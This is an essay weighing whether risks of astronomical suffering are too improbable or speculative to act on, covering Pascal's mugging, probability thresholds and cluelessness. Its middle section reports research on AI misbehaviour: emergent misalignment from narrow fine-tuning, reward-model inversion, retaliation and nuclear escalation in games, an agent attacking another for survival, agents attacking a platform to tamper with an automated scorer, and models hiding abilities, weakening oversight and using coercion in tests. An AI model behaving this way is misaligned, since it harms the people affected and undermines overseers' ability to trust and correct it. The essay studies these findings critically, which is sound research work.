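The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks could come about in many independent ways, so at least one is significantly more likely to happen than any particular one. If digital minds were impossible, for example, people could still expand factory farming or live under permanent oppression.

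Take ten routes with a 0.5% chance each. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

Now suppose instead that all ten need the same condition, which has a 1% chance, and that each route then has a 50% chance. Each still has a 0.5% chance overall. But the chance of at least one is now

0.01 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 1.0%,

because in 99% of cases none of them can happen.

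Nearly all the real routes require a civilization, or an AI, that survives and gains control of resources far beyond Earth's. Many also require software that can suffer, or a lock-in that stops anyone from fixing things later. The Center for Reducing Suffering is correct that none of the more speculative assumptions underlies every route. Still, these shared requirements make the routes far from independent, so the true answer in an example like this one would probably lie between the two results.

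The chance that at least one route leads to large-scale suffering is between the chance of the most likely route and the sum of the chances of all the routes, however the routes depend on each other. For ten routes at 0.5% each, that means between 0.5% and 5%, so counting ten equally likely routes instead of one can raise an estimate by a factor of ten at most. Ten routes at one in a billion each would give no more than one in a hundred million. The many-routes argument only helps if some of the routes are reasonably likely, which advocates have to establish separately.

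*Non-Negligible* argues that the probability of large-scale suffering from AI is not negligible, because the mechanisms that could cause it are familiar. Tyrants have caused suffering on purpose, war and factory farming have caused it through expedience and indifference, and nature has caused it for much longer than humans have. New technology has also made possible harms that earlier generations couldn't have imagined, such as destroying a city in seconds.

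How much these precedents help depends on the definition of an s-risk. If future beings suffer as much on average as beings on Earth have so far, and there are eventually a thousand times as many of them as have ever lived, their total suffering will be a thousand times greater than in all of history. That qualifies as an s-risk on the historical definition, even though nothing has got worse for the average individual. The case for s-risks on this definition rests mostly on precedent and population growth, so it is hard to argue that they are too improbable unless one expects suffering to become much rarer or expansion to fail. The precedents are much weaker evidence for a future worse than extinction. Most people don't think human history so far has been worse than an empty planet, despite slavery and war, although someone who gives full weight to farmed and wild animals might.

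### Models that go wrong in a human direction

The standard real example of a near miss is a bug at OpenAI that reversed a model's reward. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, called the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only afterwards. They suggested that the people rating the text could have stopped the training if they had had something like the cord that lets any worker in Toyota's factories halt the production line.

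The incident shows that a single mistake can reverse a model's objective without making the model less competent. But the objective was only to write short passages that people would rate highly, the researchers found the bug as soon as they looked, and the model had no way to resist them.

Later experiments bear on the claim that a misaligned AI would have random goals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned language model, giving it further training on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour from a narrow lesson *emergent misalignment*. The effect largely disappeared when Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives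 the rate of misaligned answers in Betley's experiment as 20% on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance.

Nadaf looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model. Before any harmful training, Nadaf ran the model on the same responses twice, with an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless the first time and cautious the other. The responses were the same, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from how it represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

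Nadaf then removed those directions from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without any harmful training, raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

This evidence suggests that the model already had something like a reckless character available, and the bad examples brought it out. That is roughly what one would expect if human text shapes how models go wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with goals drawn at random. However, the result comes from one model, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast in runs with Betley's data. The insecure code led to 1.8–5.2% misaligned answers and the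 educational version to 4.5–8.0%.

Other researchers have found large effects with different models and data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Even training on unpopular aesthetic preferences can have a similar effect, according to *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) report in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* that narrow fine-tuning can make models mirror human antisocial behaviour.

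An experiment on a reward model may matter more for near misses. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, so its preferences shape what that model learns. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a reward model on 1,000 harmful pairs of answers from a single domain inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The same data affected the underlying language model less completely. So a small amount of bad data can invert a reward model's preferences well beyond the domain the data came from, without any coding error. A developer would still have to use such data, and then fail to notice that the reward model now scored the wrong answers higher.

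None of these rates measures a desire for suffering. In Nadaf's test, a second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and a coherent answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30. Reckless investment advice and a wish to torture people could both count as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models on eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that two models with almost the same overall rate can differ substantially in what they do wrong.

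### Tests of retaliation and escalation

Games between AI agents come closer to testing vengeance. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) describes an experiment in which each player repeatedly chooses an amount, and a higher amount from one reduces the other's profit. The researchers made a language model's opponent jump to 5.625, and the model responded with 5.0. In the next round they cut the opponent's amount to 2.5, and the model lowered its own to 3.75. The researchers interpret this as retaliation followed by forgiveness.

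The retaliation was mild. Under the experiment's profit formula, the model's most profitable response to 5.625 would have been about 4.7, so choosing 5.0 gave up roughly 0.1 units of profit. If both players face the same formula, two purely self-interested players would also settle on 5.0, so the choice need not reflect a desire to hurt anyone.

A 2025 survey, *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, describes a similar pattern in older models, which rarely defected first but generally responded in kind. GPT-4 retaliated more strongly than some other models, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 tended to be more forgiving than human players. Punishment may also work less well among AIs than among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents decided how much to contribute to their group and could then punish one another. Being able to punish sustains cooperation when people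 play this game, but it did not increase cooperation among the agents, whatever the size of the model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models in a scenario with much higher stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises (329 turns in total). On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks occurred but were rare. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

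The finding about threats is the most relevant to s-risks, since the conflict route requires threats to fail. If AIs generally gave way or compromised, that route would be less worrying. But Payne set up a contest between hostile powers, and the models' behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline. In games with a deadline, it was much more willing to escalate and won 75%.

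A few words of framing can greatly change a model's behavior. In a simulation of scarcity in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), GPT-4o attacked another agent to take its energy in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the instructions presented the situation as a game. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and three smaller models never attacked with either set of instructions. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only about six trials per condition. GPT-4o's stated reason was survival, so this is evidence of ruthlessness under pressure rather than spite.

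The most serious incident outside such games came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it, and that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

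### From bad behaviour to a probability

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that studies have not shown persistent malign objectives in the leading released models. In staged tests, however, models have hidden their abilities, weakened oversight and used coercion to reach goals under pressure. This research contains no clear example of an AI that simply wants others to suffer, but it does contain several of AIs harming others when it is useful.

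Neither observation can be turned into a probability of astronomical suffering. For an AI with a harmful motive, that probability is a product:

P(s-risk) = P(motive) × P(enough power, given the motive) × P(astronomical suffering, given both).

The experiments provide evidence only about the motive, and they measure something narrower than P(motive). The 40.7% for Llama is the share of misaligned answers to certain questions after researchers deliberately trained the model on bad data. To estimate P(motive) from this figure, we would need to know how often developers will train powerful systems in a comparable way, whether the effect survives their attempts to correct it, and whether bad answers reflect a lasting goal. The product also leaves out human misuse and indifference, which don't require a harmful motive in the AI.

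Researchers also choose scenarios where they expect to find problems. Anthropic urges caution about the failure rates from its own audits because it deliberately searches for interesting failures and often tailors the details to particular models. This tends to make failures look more common than they are in ordinary use. Anthropic adds that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test, which can hide failures.

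Experiments can still change an existing estimate. Suppose a researcher thinks the results on retaliation and emergent misalignment are twice as likely in a world heading for an s-risk as in one that isn't. She should then raise an estimate of 0.1% to about 0.2%, or an estimate of one in a million to about two in a million. She can't get her starting estimate from the experiments, and the factor of two is itself a guess.

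## Is the case too speculative to act on?

People who call s-risks too speculative may mean that the probability is too small to count, however bad the outcome would be, or that nobody has enough evidence to use any probability. A lottery player's chance of winning illustrates the first problem, since it is tiny but anyone can calculate it. The chance that people will be living on Mars in 2200 illustrates the second, since it might be 2% or 60% and no calculation will settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists unbounded value and imprecise probabilities as separate challenges to expected utility theory, the standard view that we should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility.

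### Pascal's mugging

The worry about tiny probabilities usually begins with a story that Bostrom published in 2009. As Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, retells it, a man in a dark alley claims to have magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but he can't completely rule out the magic. If the wallet is worth ten happy days to him, giving it up has the higher expected value whenever the chance that the man is honest exceeds

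10 / 10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁷.

If Pascal thinks the chance is lower than that, the man can promise more days. Most people think Pascal should keep his wallet.

Some arguments for s-risk work look a lot like the man's offer. Dawn thinks this work is 10¹² times better than the alternatives before we consider probability. If so, it would still be a thousand times better even if s-risks were a billion times less likely than the problems the alternatives address.

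Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes that we treat probabilities below some very low threshold as zero when we make decisions, whatever is at stake. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested the idea in a letter of 1714. It lets us refuse the stranger in Pascal's mugging, who asks for a wallet in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. It would also let a sceptic ignore any s-risk whose probability is below the threshold.

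### What a threshold costs

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every theory of how to rank uncertain prospects has a consequence that is hard to accept. Its main example concerns years of happy life, but the paper notes that years of suffering lead to the same problem.

Suppose you face a year of torment for certain. A devil offers to reduce its probability by 0.1% in exchange for making it ten times as long if it happens. That trade looks terrible, but after 50,000 such trades you would almost certainly escape torment altogether, with a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of suffering it for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years.

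If every trade makes your situation worse, the final position is worse than the first, so you should prefer a certain year of torment to a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of longer torment. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory that implies this *reckless*. On a *timid* theory, at least one trade is acceptable, so a slight reduction in probability can justify any increase in the suffering, however large. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

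Ignoring risks below a probability threshold is a form of timidity, and it gives especially strange results for suffering. If the threshold were one in a million, we would have to prefer a 0.9-in-a-million chance that 10²⁰ people suffer torment to a 1.1-in-a-million chance that one person does. Beckstead and Thomas don't find this tenable. They think their arguments weigh even more heavily against timidity about suffering than against timidity about good things, and each additional year of a bad life doesn't seem to them less bad than the one before.

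Another difficulty is that the result can depend on how finely we divide the possibilities. If s-risks have a total probability of 0.1%, we could describe them as 10,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in 10 million. Every scenario would fall below a threshold of one in a million, although their combined probability is a thousand times that threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas discuss a repair called tail discounting, under which we ignore a bad outcome (except to break ties) if the probability of an outcome *at least that bad* is below the threshold. Dividing s-risks into smaller scenarios then makes no difference. But we can still end up ignoring the most extreme outcomes, and the case for s-risk work often depends on those.

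This example uses invented figures, with one unit equal to all the suffering on Earth so far. There is a 0.1% chance of a future with 1,000 units of suffering, and a one-in-10-million chance of a future with a trillion units. The milder future contributes 1 unit of expected suffering, and the extreme one 100,000. Tail discounting with a threshold of one in a million removes the extreme future, and with it more than 99.99% of the expected suffering. Someone could therefore accept that s-risks in general are likely enough to count and still reject DiGiovanni's argument for concentrating on the worst of them.

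Tail discounting doesn't get rid of long shots, either. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any modest payoff that is certain, and that bet hardly seems more sensible than one just below the threshold. Cibinel (2023) argues that precise versions of the threshold rule lead either to verdicts as fanatical as those they were meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

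### What it costs to have no threshold

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either save one life for certain by paying for malaria nets or fund research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many blissful lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

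Wilkinson also finds this verdict counterintuitive, but he thinks the alternatives are worse. Anyone who rejects it must sometimes let a decision depend on remote events that none of the options affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. He also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities deserve much trust. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people often treat 1% as zero, their feeling that s-risks are too unlikely to matter is weak evidence.

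Recklessness would help advocates of s-risk work less than they might hope. Beckstead and Thomas show that, under a few weak assumptions, someone who is reckless about happy lives must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any certain finite payoff, and that infinite suffering raises a similar problem. S-risks, as usually described, are finite, so a reckless person should care more about a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of literally endless torment, for example in hell, than about a 10% chance of a galaxy full of suffering.

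There may be a middle position. According to a *Summary* of Christian Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney thinks sceptics should prefer *permissivism*, the view that preferences between long shots and safer options can be incomplete. Presumably one person could then work on a very improbable s-risk and another could decline to without either making a mistake.

Advocates don't have to settle this dispute if s-risks are reasonably likely. An s-risk with a 0.1% probability would be about as likely as many dangers that people routinely insure against, and taking it seriously would not be reckless.

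### Are s-risks above a sensible threshold?

*Non-Negligible*, an essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, mentions one in a million, a billion and a trillion as possible cutoffs below which a probability could be neglected, and says that any choice feels somewhat arbitrary. It concludes that it is unreasonable to treat the probability of an s-risk as low enough to neglect.

But the essay never gives a probability, or even a lower bound, to compare with those thresholds. Its reasons make s-risks more plausible, but the probability could still be as low as one in 10 million. For example, the essay argues that in an enormous future population, a disaster affecting only a tiny fraction of individuals could still cause astronomical suffering. Under the historical definition, this makes it easier for a disaster to count as an s-risk. But the argument does little to show that a future worse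 than extinction is likely, and it assumes that the enormous population will exist.

The published guesses are more useful here. A probability of 0.1% is a thousand times higher than a threshold of one in a million, and even the estimate of 1 in 30,000 for sign errors alone is about 33 times higher. A guess of 0.1% could be too high by a factor of a hundred and still be above the threshold. Guesses from comment threads could easily be wrong by more than that, but the probability of s-risks as historically defined is probably still above one in a million, though this is much less clear for the worst ones.

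### One person's chance of making a difference

Even if the outcome is fairly likely, the chance that a particular person's work prevents it will be much smaller. Take an s-risk with a probability of 0.1%, and suppose that the whole field removes 1% of it. If 100 people contribute equally, each of them has a chance of

0.1% × 1% × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

of making the difference. Extinction work has the same structure. The table uses invented numbers of workers, and assumes that each field removes 1% of its risk.

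| Work | Probability of the outcome | Workers | Chance that the field prevents it | Chance per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-risks | 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Extinction | 10% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| Extinction, larger field | 10% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Extinction, lower risk | 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Sign errors only | 1 in 30,000 | 100 | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 300 million |

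A minimum chance of success per worker would exclude the s-risk researcher but keep an extinction researcher in a field of 1,000 only if it were set between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million. It is hard to think of a reason to set it there except to get that result. If the extinction field has 10,000 workers, or the probability of extinction is 1%, no threshold would exclude only the s-risk researcher. An extinction researcher who dismisses s-risk work as Pascal's mugging should check whether their own chance of success is about as small.

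Narrower s-risks are easier to separate from extinction risk. The researcher who works only on sign errors has a chance 300 times smaller than that of the extinction researcher in the second row, so there is much more room for a threshold between them. If some extreme s-risk had a probability of one in a billion, each of 100 people working on it would have a chance of 1 in 10 trillion. A sceptic could reasonably ignore that and still support work on extinction.

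There is also a good reason not to apply a threshold to individual workers. If each of the 100 s-risk researchers ignores a 1-in-10-million chance of making a difference, they will all stop, although together they had a 1-in-100,000 chance. Splitting the same work among more people would make it look less worthwhile, just as splitting an outcome into more scenarios makes it seem to disappear. Tail discounting avoids this because it ignores improbable outcomes, not small changes in probability. If the outcome has a probability of 0.1% and the threshold is one in a million, the outcome counts, and so does a researcher's tiny reduction in its probability.

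Wilkinson discusses another of Monton's arguments for caring about one's own chance of success. Someone who took enough long shots would do well on average, but nobody lives long enough to take that many. Wilkinson replies that this matters less in ethics, because many people are making separate decisions and some of their long shots will succeed.

His reply works only if the long shots are at least partly independent. The 100 s-risk researchers are all trying to change a single future, so their successes can't average out over many cases. The reply works better for long shots at many different problems. With 100,000 independent problems, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, the chance of solving at least one is about 63%, but there are probably nowhere near that many separate problems with such high stakes. So anyone who goes into s-risk work should expect that their work will almost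 certainly make no difference to whether an s-risk happens, and most extinction researchers should expect the same of their own work.

### Estimates without a track record

Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past cases that shows how often something happens. An insurer, for example, can look at thousands of house fires. Nobody has observed an s-risk, a superintelligent AI, or a civilization spread over many star systems, and people can reasonably disagree about which past events are similar enough to use.

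The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide cites factory farming as a single event that plausibly caused a large share of all the suffering on Earth so far. Large-scale suffering therefore doesn't look rare if we judge by past technological revolutions, since at least one of them greatly increased suffering. But there are no past cases of suffering on an astronomical scale.

When an event has never happened, the estimate of its probability depends on what we count as a trial and when we start counting. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability of 1/(n + 2) for an event that has not happened in n trials. People have been farming for about 100 centuries, which would give an s-risk about a 1% chance of starting in the next century. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, which would give about 0.03%. Neither figure is reliable, because they differ by a factor of 30 only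 due to the starting point, and none of those centuries contained the technology people are worried about.

Forecasters will not get much feedback on their estimates of s-risks. If one researcher puts the chance of an s-risk at 0.1% and another at one in a million, both should expect not to see one occur in their lifetimes. They could test their judgment on related questions, such as when an AI capability will appear, but doing well on those doesn't show that they can estimate the probability of astronomical suffering.

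Weak evidence about how likely a risk is doesn't show that the risk is unlikely. Suppose a researcher can't decide whether the probability is 1% or one in a million, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better estimate. Her overall probability is the average of the two, about 0.5%, which is half the higher estimate but about 5,000 times the lower one.

A sceptic will see this as the main problem. If uncertainty always pulls the average towards the highest estimate, anyone can raise the probability by inventing a frightening model and asking others to give it a little credence. The researcher needs a reason to give 1% a weight of half rather than one in ten thousand, since the lower weight would reduce her overall probability to about two in a million. Some philosophers think she should keep the whole range from one in a million to 1%. That range accurately reflects what she knows,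 but she may not be able to decide what to do with it, because other work may look better at one end and worse at the other.

### Vivid stories and horrific ones

Psychological biases influence estimates more when the evidence is thin. One is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one that it implies. "Two AIs go to war, one threatens to torture simulated people, and the other refuses to give way" sounds more convincing than "something goes badly wrong between AIs", although each added detail can only make the story less likely.

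People also overestimate the probability of things that come easily to mind. Someone who has spent years thinking about s-risks is especially prone to this.

Other biases push in the opposite direction. Thinking about torment on a huge scale is unpleasant, and many people would rather not do it for long enough to form an opinion. Wilkinson notes that people underestimate some risks out of optimism and treat many small probabilities as zero. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen, which matters if s-risks have many possible causes. Preventing extinction also appeals to people because it might save them and their families, while the victims of an s-risk could be strange digital minds in the distant future. That probably affects how much attention people give to s-risks more than their estimates of the risk.

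We can't assume that these biases cancel out, because they may affect different people. Vividness may inflate the estimates of the few who study s-risks, while aversion may keep almost everyone else from making one. Published estimates come mostly from people who were willing to think about the subject, so any overall bias in them is perhaps more likely to be upwards, though nobody has measured this. Pointing to an opposing bias is also a poor substitute for checking the steps of a particular scenario.

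### Critics of speculative risk research

Some critics think the wider study of existential risk is already too speculative. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that researchers have favoured risks such as AI over better-documented ones such as climate change partly because they can tell a seemingly more complete story about how AI would kill everyone. They also warn that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is. They know of no practical and consistent answer to Pascal's mugging, and suggest that the field adopt a simple threshold or a test of plausibility to avoid devoting resources to highly improbable or fictional events.

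Cremer and Kemp don't discuss s-risks by name, but much of their criticism applies to s-risks, often more strongly. A typical scenario for extinction by AI requires a powerful, misaligned system. Many s-risk scenarios also require software that can suffer and a reason to create enormous amounts of that software. Cremer and Kemp's complaint about vague definitions applies too, since two careful researchers could disagree about whether the same future is an s-risk.

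The paper's test of plausibility may not exclude much, though. Elsewhere, the paper defines "plausible" as consistent with our background knowledge. Permanent tyranny and the spread of factory farming surely pass that test, and conscious software may too, since nobody has shown that it is impossible. A stricter test would need a probability, which we would again have to guess.

Parts of Cremer and Kemp's argument are more favorable to s-risk work. They object that the usual definitions of existential risk depend on a contested vision of humanity's potential, in which settling space and creating vast numbers of happy people are central. Preventing torment doesn't depend on that vision. They also suggest that it might be easier to start by specifying dystopias that we should avoid under most theories of value. A future full of intense suffering would be an obvious candidate.

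Since 2021, researchers have been able to study misbehaviour in much more capable AI systems, so concern about misaligned AI no longer rests only on hypothetical systems. The later steps towards astronomical suffering are still about as speculative as they were then.

Cremer and Kemp worry most that speculative dangers will become an excuse for drastic measures, such as the worldwide surveillance system that Bostrom has discussed as a defence against dangerous technologies. A 0.1% guess with no track record would be a very poor reason to build one, especially since a permanent surveillance state could itself create an s-risk. Paying 100 people to study the problem requires much less confidence, because if the guess is wrong, we lose mostly their time and salaries.

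## Can anyone predict what would reduce the risk?

Paying 100 people to study s-risks could do harm beyond the cost of their salaries if their work made an s-risk more likely. Critics who think s-risks are too hard to influence doubt that anyone can rule this out. Astronomical suffering would probably require a civilization spread far beyond Earth, which may be centuries away. Its causes depend on things nobody knows yet, such as which computations can suffer and what the most powerful AIs will want, so an action meant to lower the risk may just as easily raise it. For example, aligning AI with its designers' intentions could stop an indifferent AI from taking over, but the Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its guide that it could also give malevolent people control of a powerful technology.

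Not knowing the direction does the most damage, but only if the ignorance is nearly complete. Suppose an action will change the risk by a fixed amount, and p is the probability that the change is downwards. The expected reduction is then

(2p − 1) × the fixed amount.

If p is 50%, the expected reduction is zero. If p is 55%, the expected reduction is a tenth of the full effect, and if p is 75%, it is half. Even a p slightly above 50% therefore gives some expected reduction, and much of the dispute is about whether anyone has good reason to believe p is that high.

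The evidence on forecasting doesn't settle whether anyone can predict what would reduce the risk. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2023) discusses Philip Tetlock's finding that the accuracy of experts' political predictions fell towards chance about five years out but stayed significantly above it. Tarsney knows of no substantial collection of forecasts that look more than a century ahead.

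### How long would an improvement last?

Tarsney's paper examines strategies that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on how much better that state is, how far our efforts raise its probability, how long it would last, and how long the worse state would have lasted otherwise. For example, if we try to help civilization survive, a later catastrophe could destroy it anyway. If civilization had died out, a new one might have evolved or arrived from elsewhere. After either event, our action stops producing benefits because the state of the world no longer depends on it.

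In the model, such events have a constant annual probability, r, starting a thousand years from now, so a difference lasts 1/r years on average. An action that prevents one unit of suffering a year would therefore prevent about 100 units in total if r is 1%, and about a million if r is one in a million.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce 10,000 extra years of healthy life. Research on preventing pandemics would slightly lower the chance of an existential catastrophe. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of Tarsney's paper gives the values of r below which the research does more expected good. The last column is 1/r.

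| Assumption about the future | Research wins if r is below | Average duration at that r |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity settles other star systems, and its potential value grows with the cube of time | 0.000135 | 7,400 years |
| Humanity stays on Earth and stops growing | 0.000000012 | 83 million years |
| As in the row above, but with at least 100 times as much value as Earth supports today, and research that cuts near-term risk by at least 1 in 10 billion | 0.006 | 170 years |

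Tarsney thinks 0.000135 is near the high end of plausible values, so the research is probably the better option if humanity settles space. If humanity stays on Earth, the result depends heavily on the other assumptions.

Uncertainty about which model is right favours the research, because even a small chance of an enormous future dominates the average. In one of Tarsney's examples, the research comes out over a hundred billion times better. The example assigns a probability of one in a thousand to space settlement, one in a thousand to a very low r, and one in a million to a future with extremely dense populations around each star. If the last two are independent, the probability that all three hold is one in a trillion. Someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million would not accept the result.

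For s-risks, whether the worse state would last is a smaller problem than whether the better one would. Suffering has to last a very long time or spread very far to become astronomical, so anyone who expects an s-risk already expects this. The better state may be much less durable. If people stop one dictator from setting up a permanent regime of cruelty, and another succeeds fifty years later, they have delayed such a regime by fifty years. Good values and institutions can also erode in a civilization that survives. In the online discussion *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism (Tarsney, 2020)*, a reader called MichaelA took Tarsney's model as a reason to give slightly lower priority to existential risks other than extinction.

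Tarsney assumes that harmful side effects are not the main point of disagreement, and he uses precise probabilities throughout. His model can therefore show that an action meant to help is nearly worthless, but not that it is harmful on balance.

### Reasons on both sides

Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), asks whether our ignorance of long-run effects leaves us with no idea which action is better. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. This changes which children some of them conceive, and so everything those children go on to do. These effects persist and don't cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects each make the world better or worse by one unit, with equal probability, the total will differ from zero by about 80 units on average.

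Greaves nevertheless thinks we can ignore such effects when deciding what to do. For every story in which helping the lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which refusing to help her does. The expected effects therefore cancel, even though the actual effects won't. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and regards it as harmless.

Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to think that one action has systematically better long-run effects, reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a donation for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving their lives probably changes the size of the future population, and the effects of that change could be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few.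 These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we have no grounds for treating them as equally strong.

S-risk work often looks like the second kind of case. People worry that alignment blocks one known route to mass suffering and opens another, which is very different from worrying that a researcher's commute might lead to the birth of a dictator.

### When every probability has to agree

Greaves considers whether someone in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. For example, a hypothetical project would lower the probability of an s-risk by 0.01 percentage points if it worked and raise it by 0.02 points if it backfired. The s-risk would cause a million units of suffering, and the evidence is consistent with any chance of backfiring from 10% to 50%.

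| Chance of backfiring | Change in the probability of an s-risk | Expected effect on suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.007 points | Prevents 70 units |
| 30% | −0.001 points | Prevents 10 units |
| 40% | +0.002 points | Adds 20 units |
| 50% | +0.005 points | Adds 50 units |

The project is helpful if the chance of backfiring is below one in three and harmful if it is above. This threshold stays the same however severe the s-risk is. If the s-risk were a thousand times worse, the project's effect would range from preventing 70,000 units of suffering to adding 50,000.

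The most permissive rule that Greaves discusses allows an action unless some alternative has higher expected value under every probability in the range. In this case, it allows both the project and doing nothing. A stricter rule forbids an action if some alternative is better under at least one of the probabilities, which rules out both. That seems hard to accept, since the person has to do one or the other. In the abstract of *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argues that the permissive rule, combined with how little we know about indirect effects, conflicts with many of effective altruists' priority rankings.

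Possibilities that nobody has thought of can make the range much wider. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that they make it so wide that we can't say whether any strategy has better overall consequences than another. He has also argued for work on s-risks, in the guide to reducing them that he wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk.

DiGiovanni describes two kinds of ignorance, about possibilities we know only in outline and about possibilities we have missed entirely. As an example of the first, "a misaligned AI takes over" covers both an AI that turns everything into paperclips and an AI that leaves humans 1% of the resources within reach, and the evidence doesn't determine how much weight to give each. As an example of the second, people who campaign for the welfare of digital minds may realize that they are making it easier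 for misaligned AIs to win sympathy and take power. It would then be unclear how much more pessimistic they should be about whatever else they have missed. The considerations they already know about are a poor guide, because they thought of them partly through personal interests and chance conversations.

If this argument succeeds, someone who cares only about the total consequences for all sentient beings has no more reason to do s-risk work than to do nothing. The argument doesn't imply that the work is harmful. In a 2026 post also called *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni notes that other values, such as honesty and compassion, could still guide such a person.

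Many philosophers would object to the argument's first step and ask for a single best guess. Someone who puts the invented project's chance of backfiring at 30% should then support it. Greaves thinks this view may be right. She and the philosopher William MacAskill have also argued that the case for reducing AI risk holds even with a reasonable range of probabilities. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire, and that choosing one number from the range is arbitrary. Precise probabilities would let people choose, but the choice would be no better informed. A colleague who guesses 40% should oppose the same project, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

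A second objection is that ordinary decisions also involve things we haven't thought of, and nobody concludes that we can't choose a career or a doctor. DiGiovanni replies that we understand everyday decisions well enough to compare the options without relying on arbitrary details. That is plausible for clear cases, but it leaves unclear exactly which decisions we understand well enough. A narrow project whose effects researchers can check might qualify, at least with respect to its immediate aim.

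### Aiming at a lock-in that comes soon

The guide's main reply to cluelessness is that people can try to influence an AI lock-in, since they would then have to predict their effects only up to that event. In Tarsney's model, a lock-in would correspond to a very low r.

This reply assumes that lock-in will happen soon and will last, that we can tell which locked-in states are more prone to s-risks, and that we know how to make the safer ones more likely. Telling these states apart is difficult, and the guide admits that it may also be hard to stop the world from drifting gradually into a bad one, with no single event to prevent.

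An event can be hard to predict even if it will happen soon. Short-range forecasts usually concern things like elections and price changes, which have happened many times before, but nobody has seen an AI lock in its goals. DiGiovanni now thinks that even a focus on lock-in fails, because we can't control our effects on such events precisely enough or compare the states that might follow.

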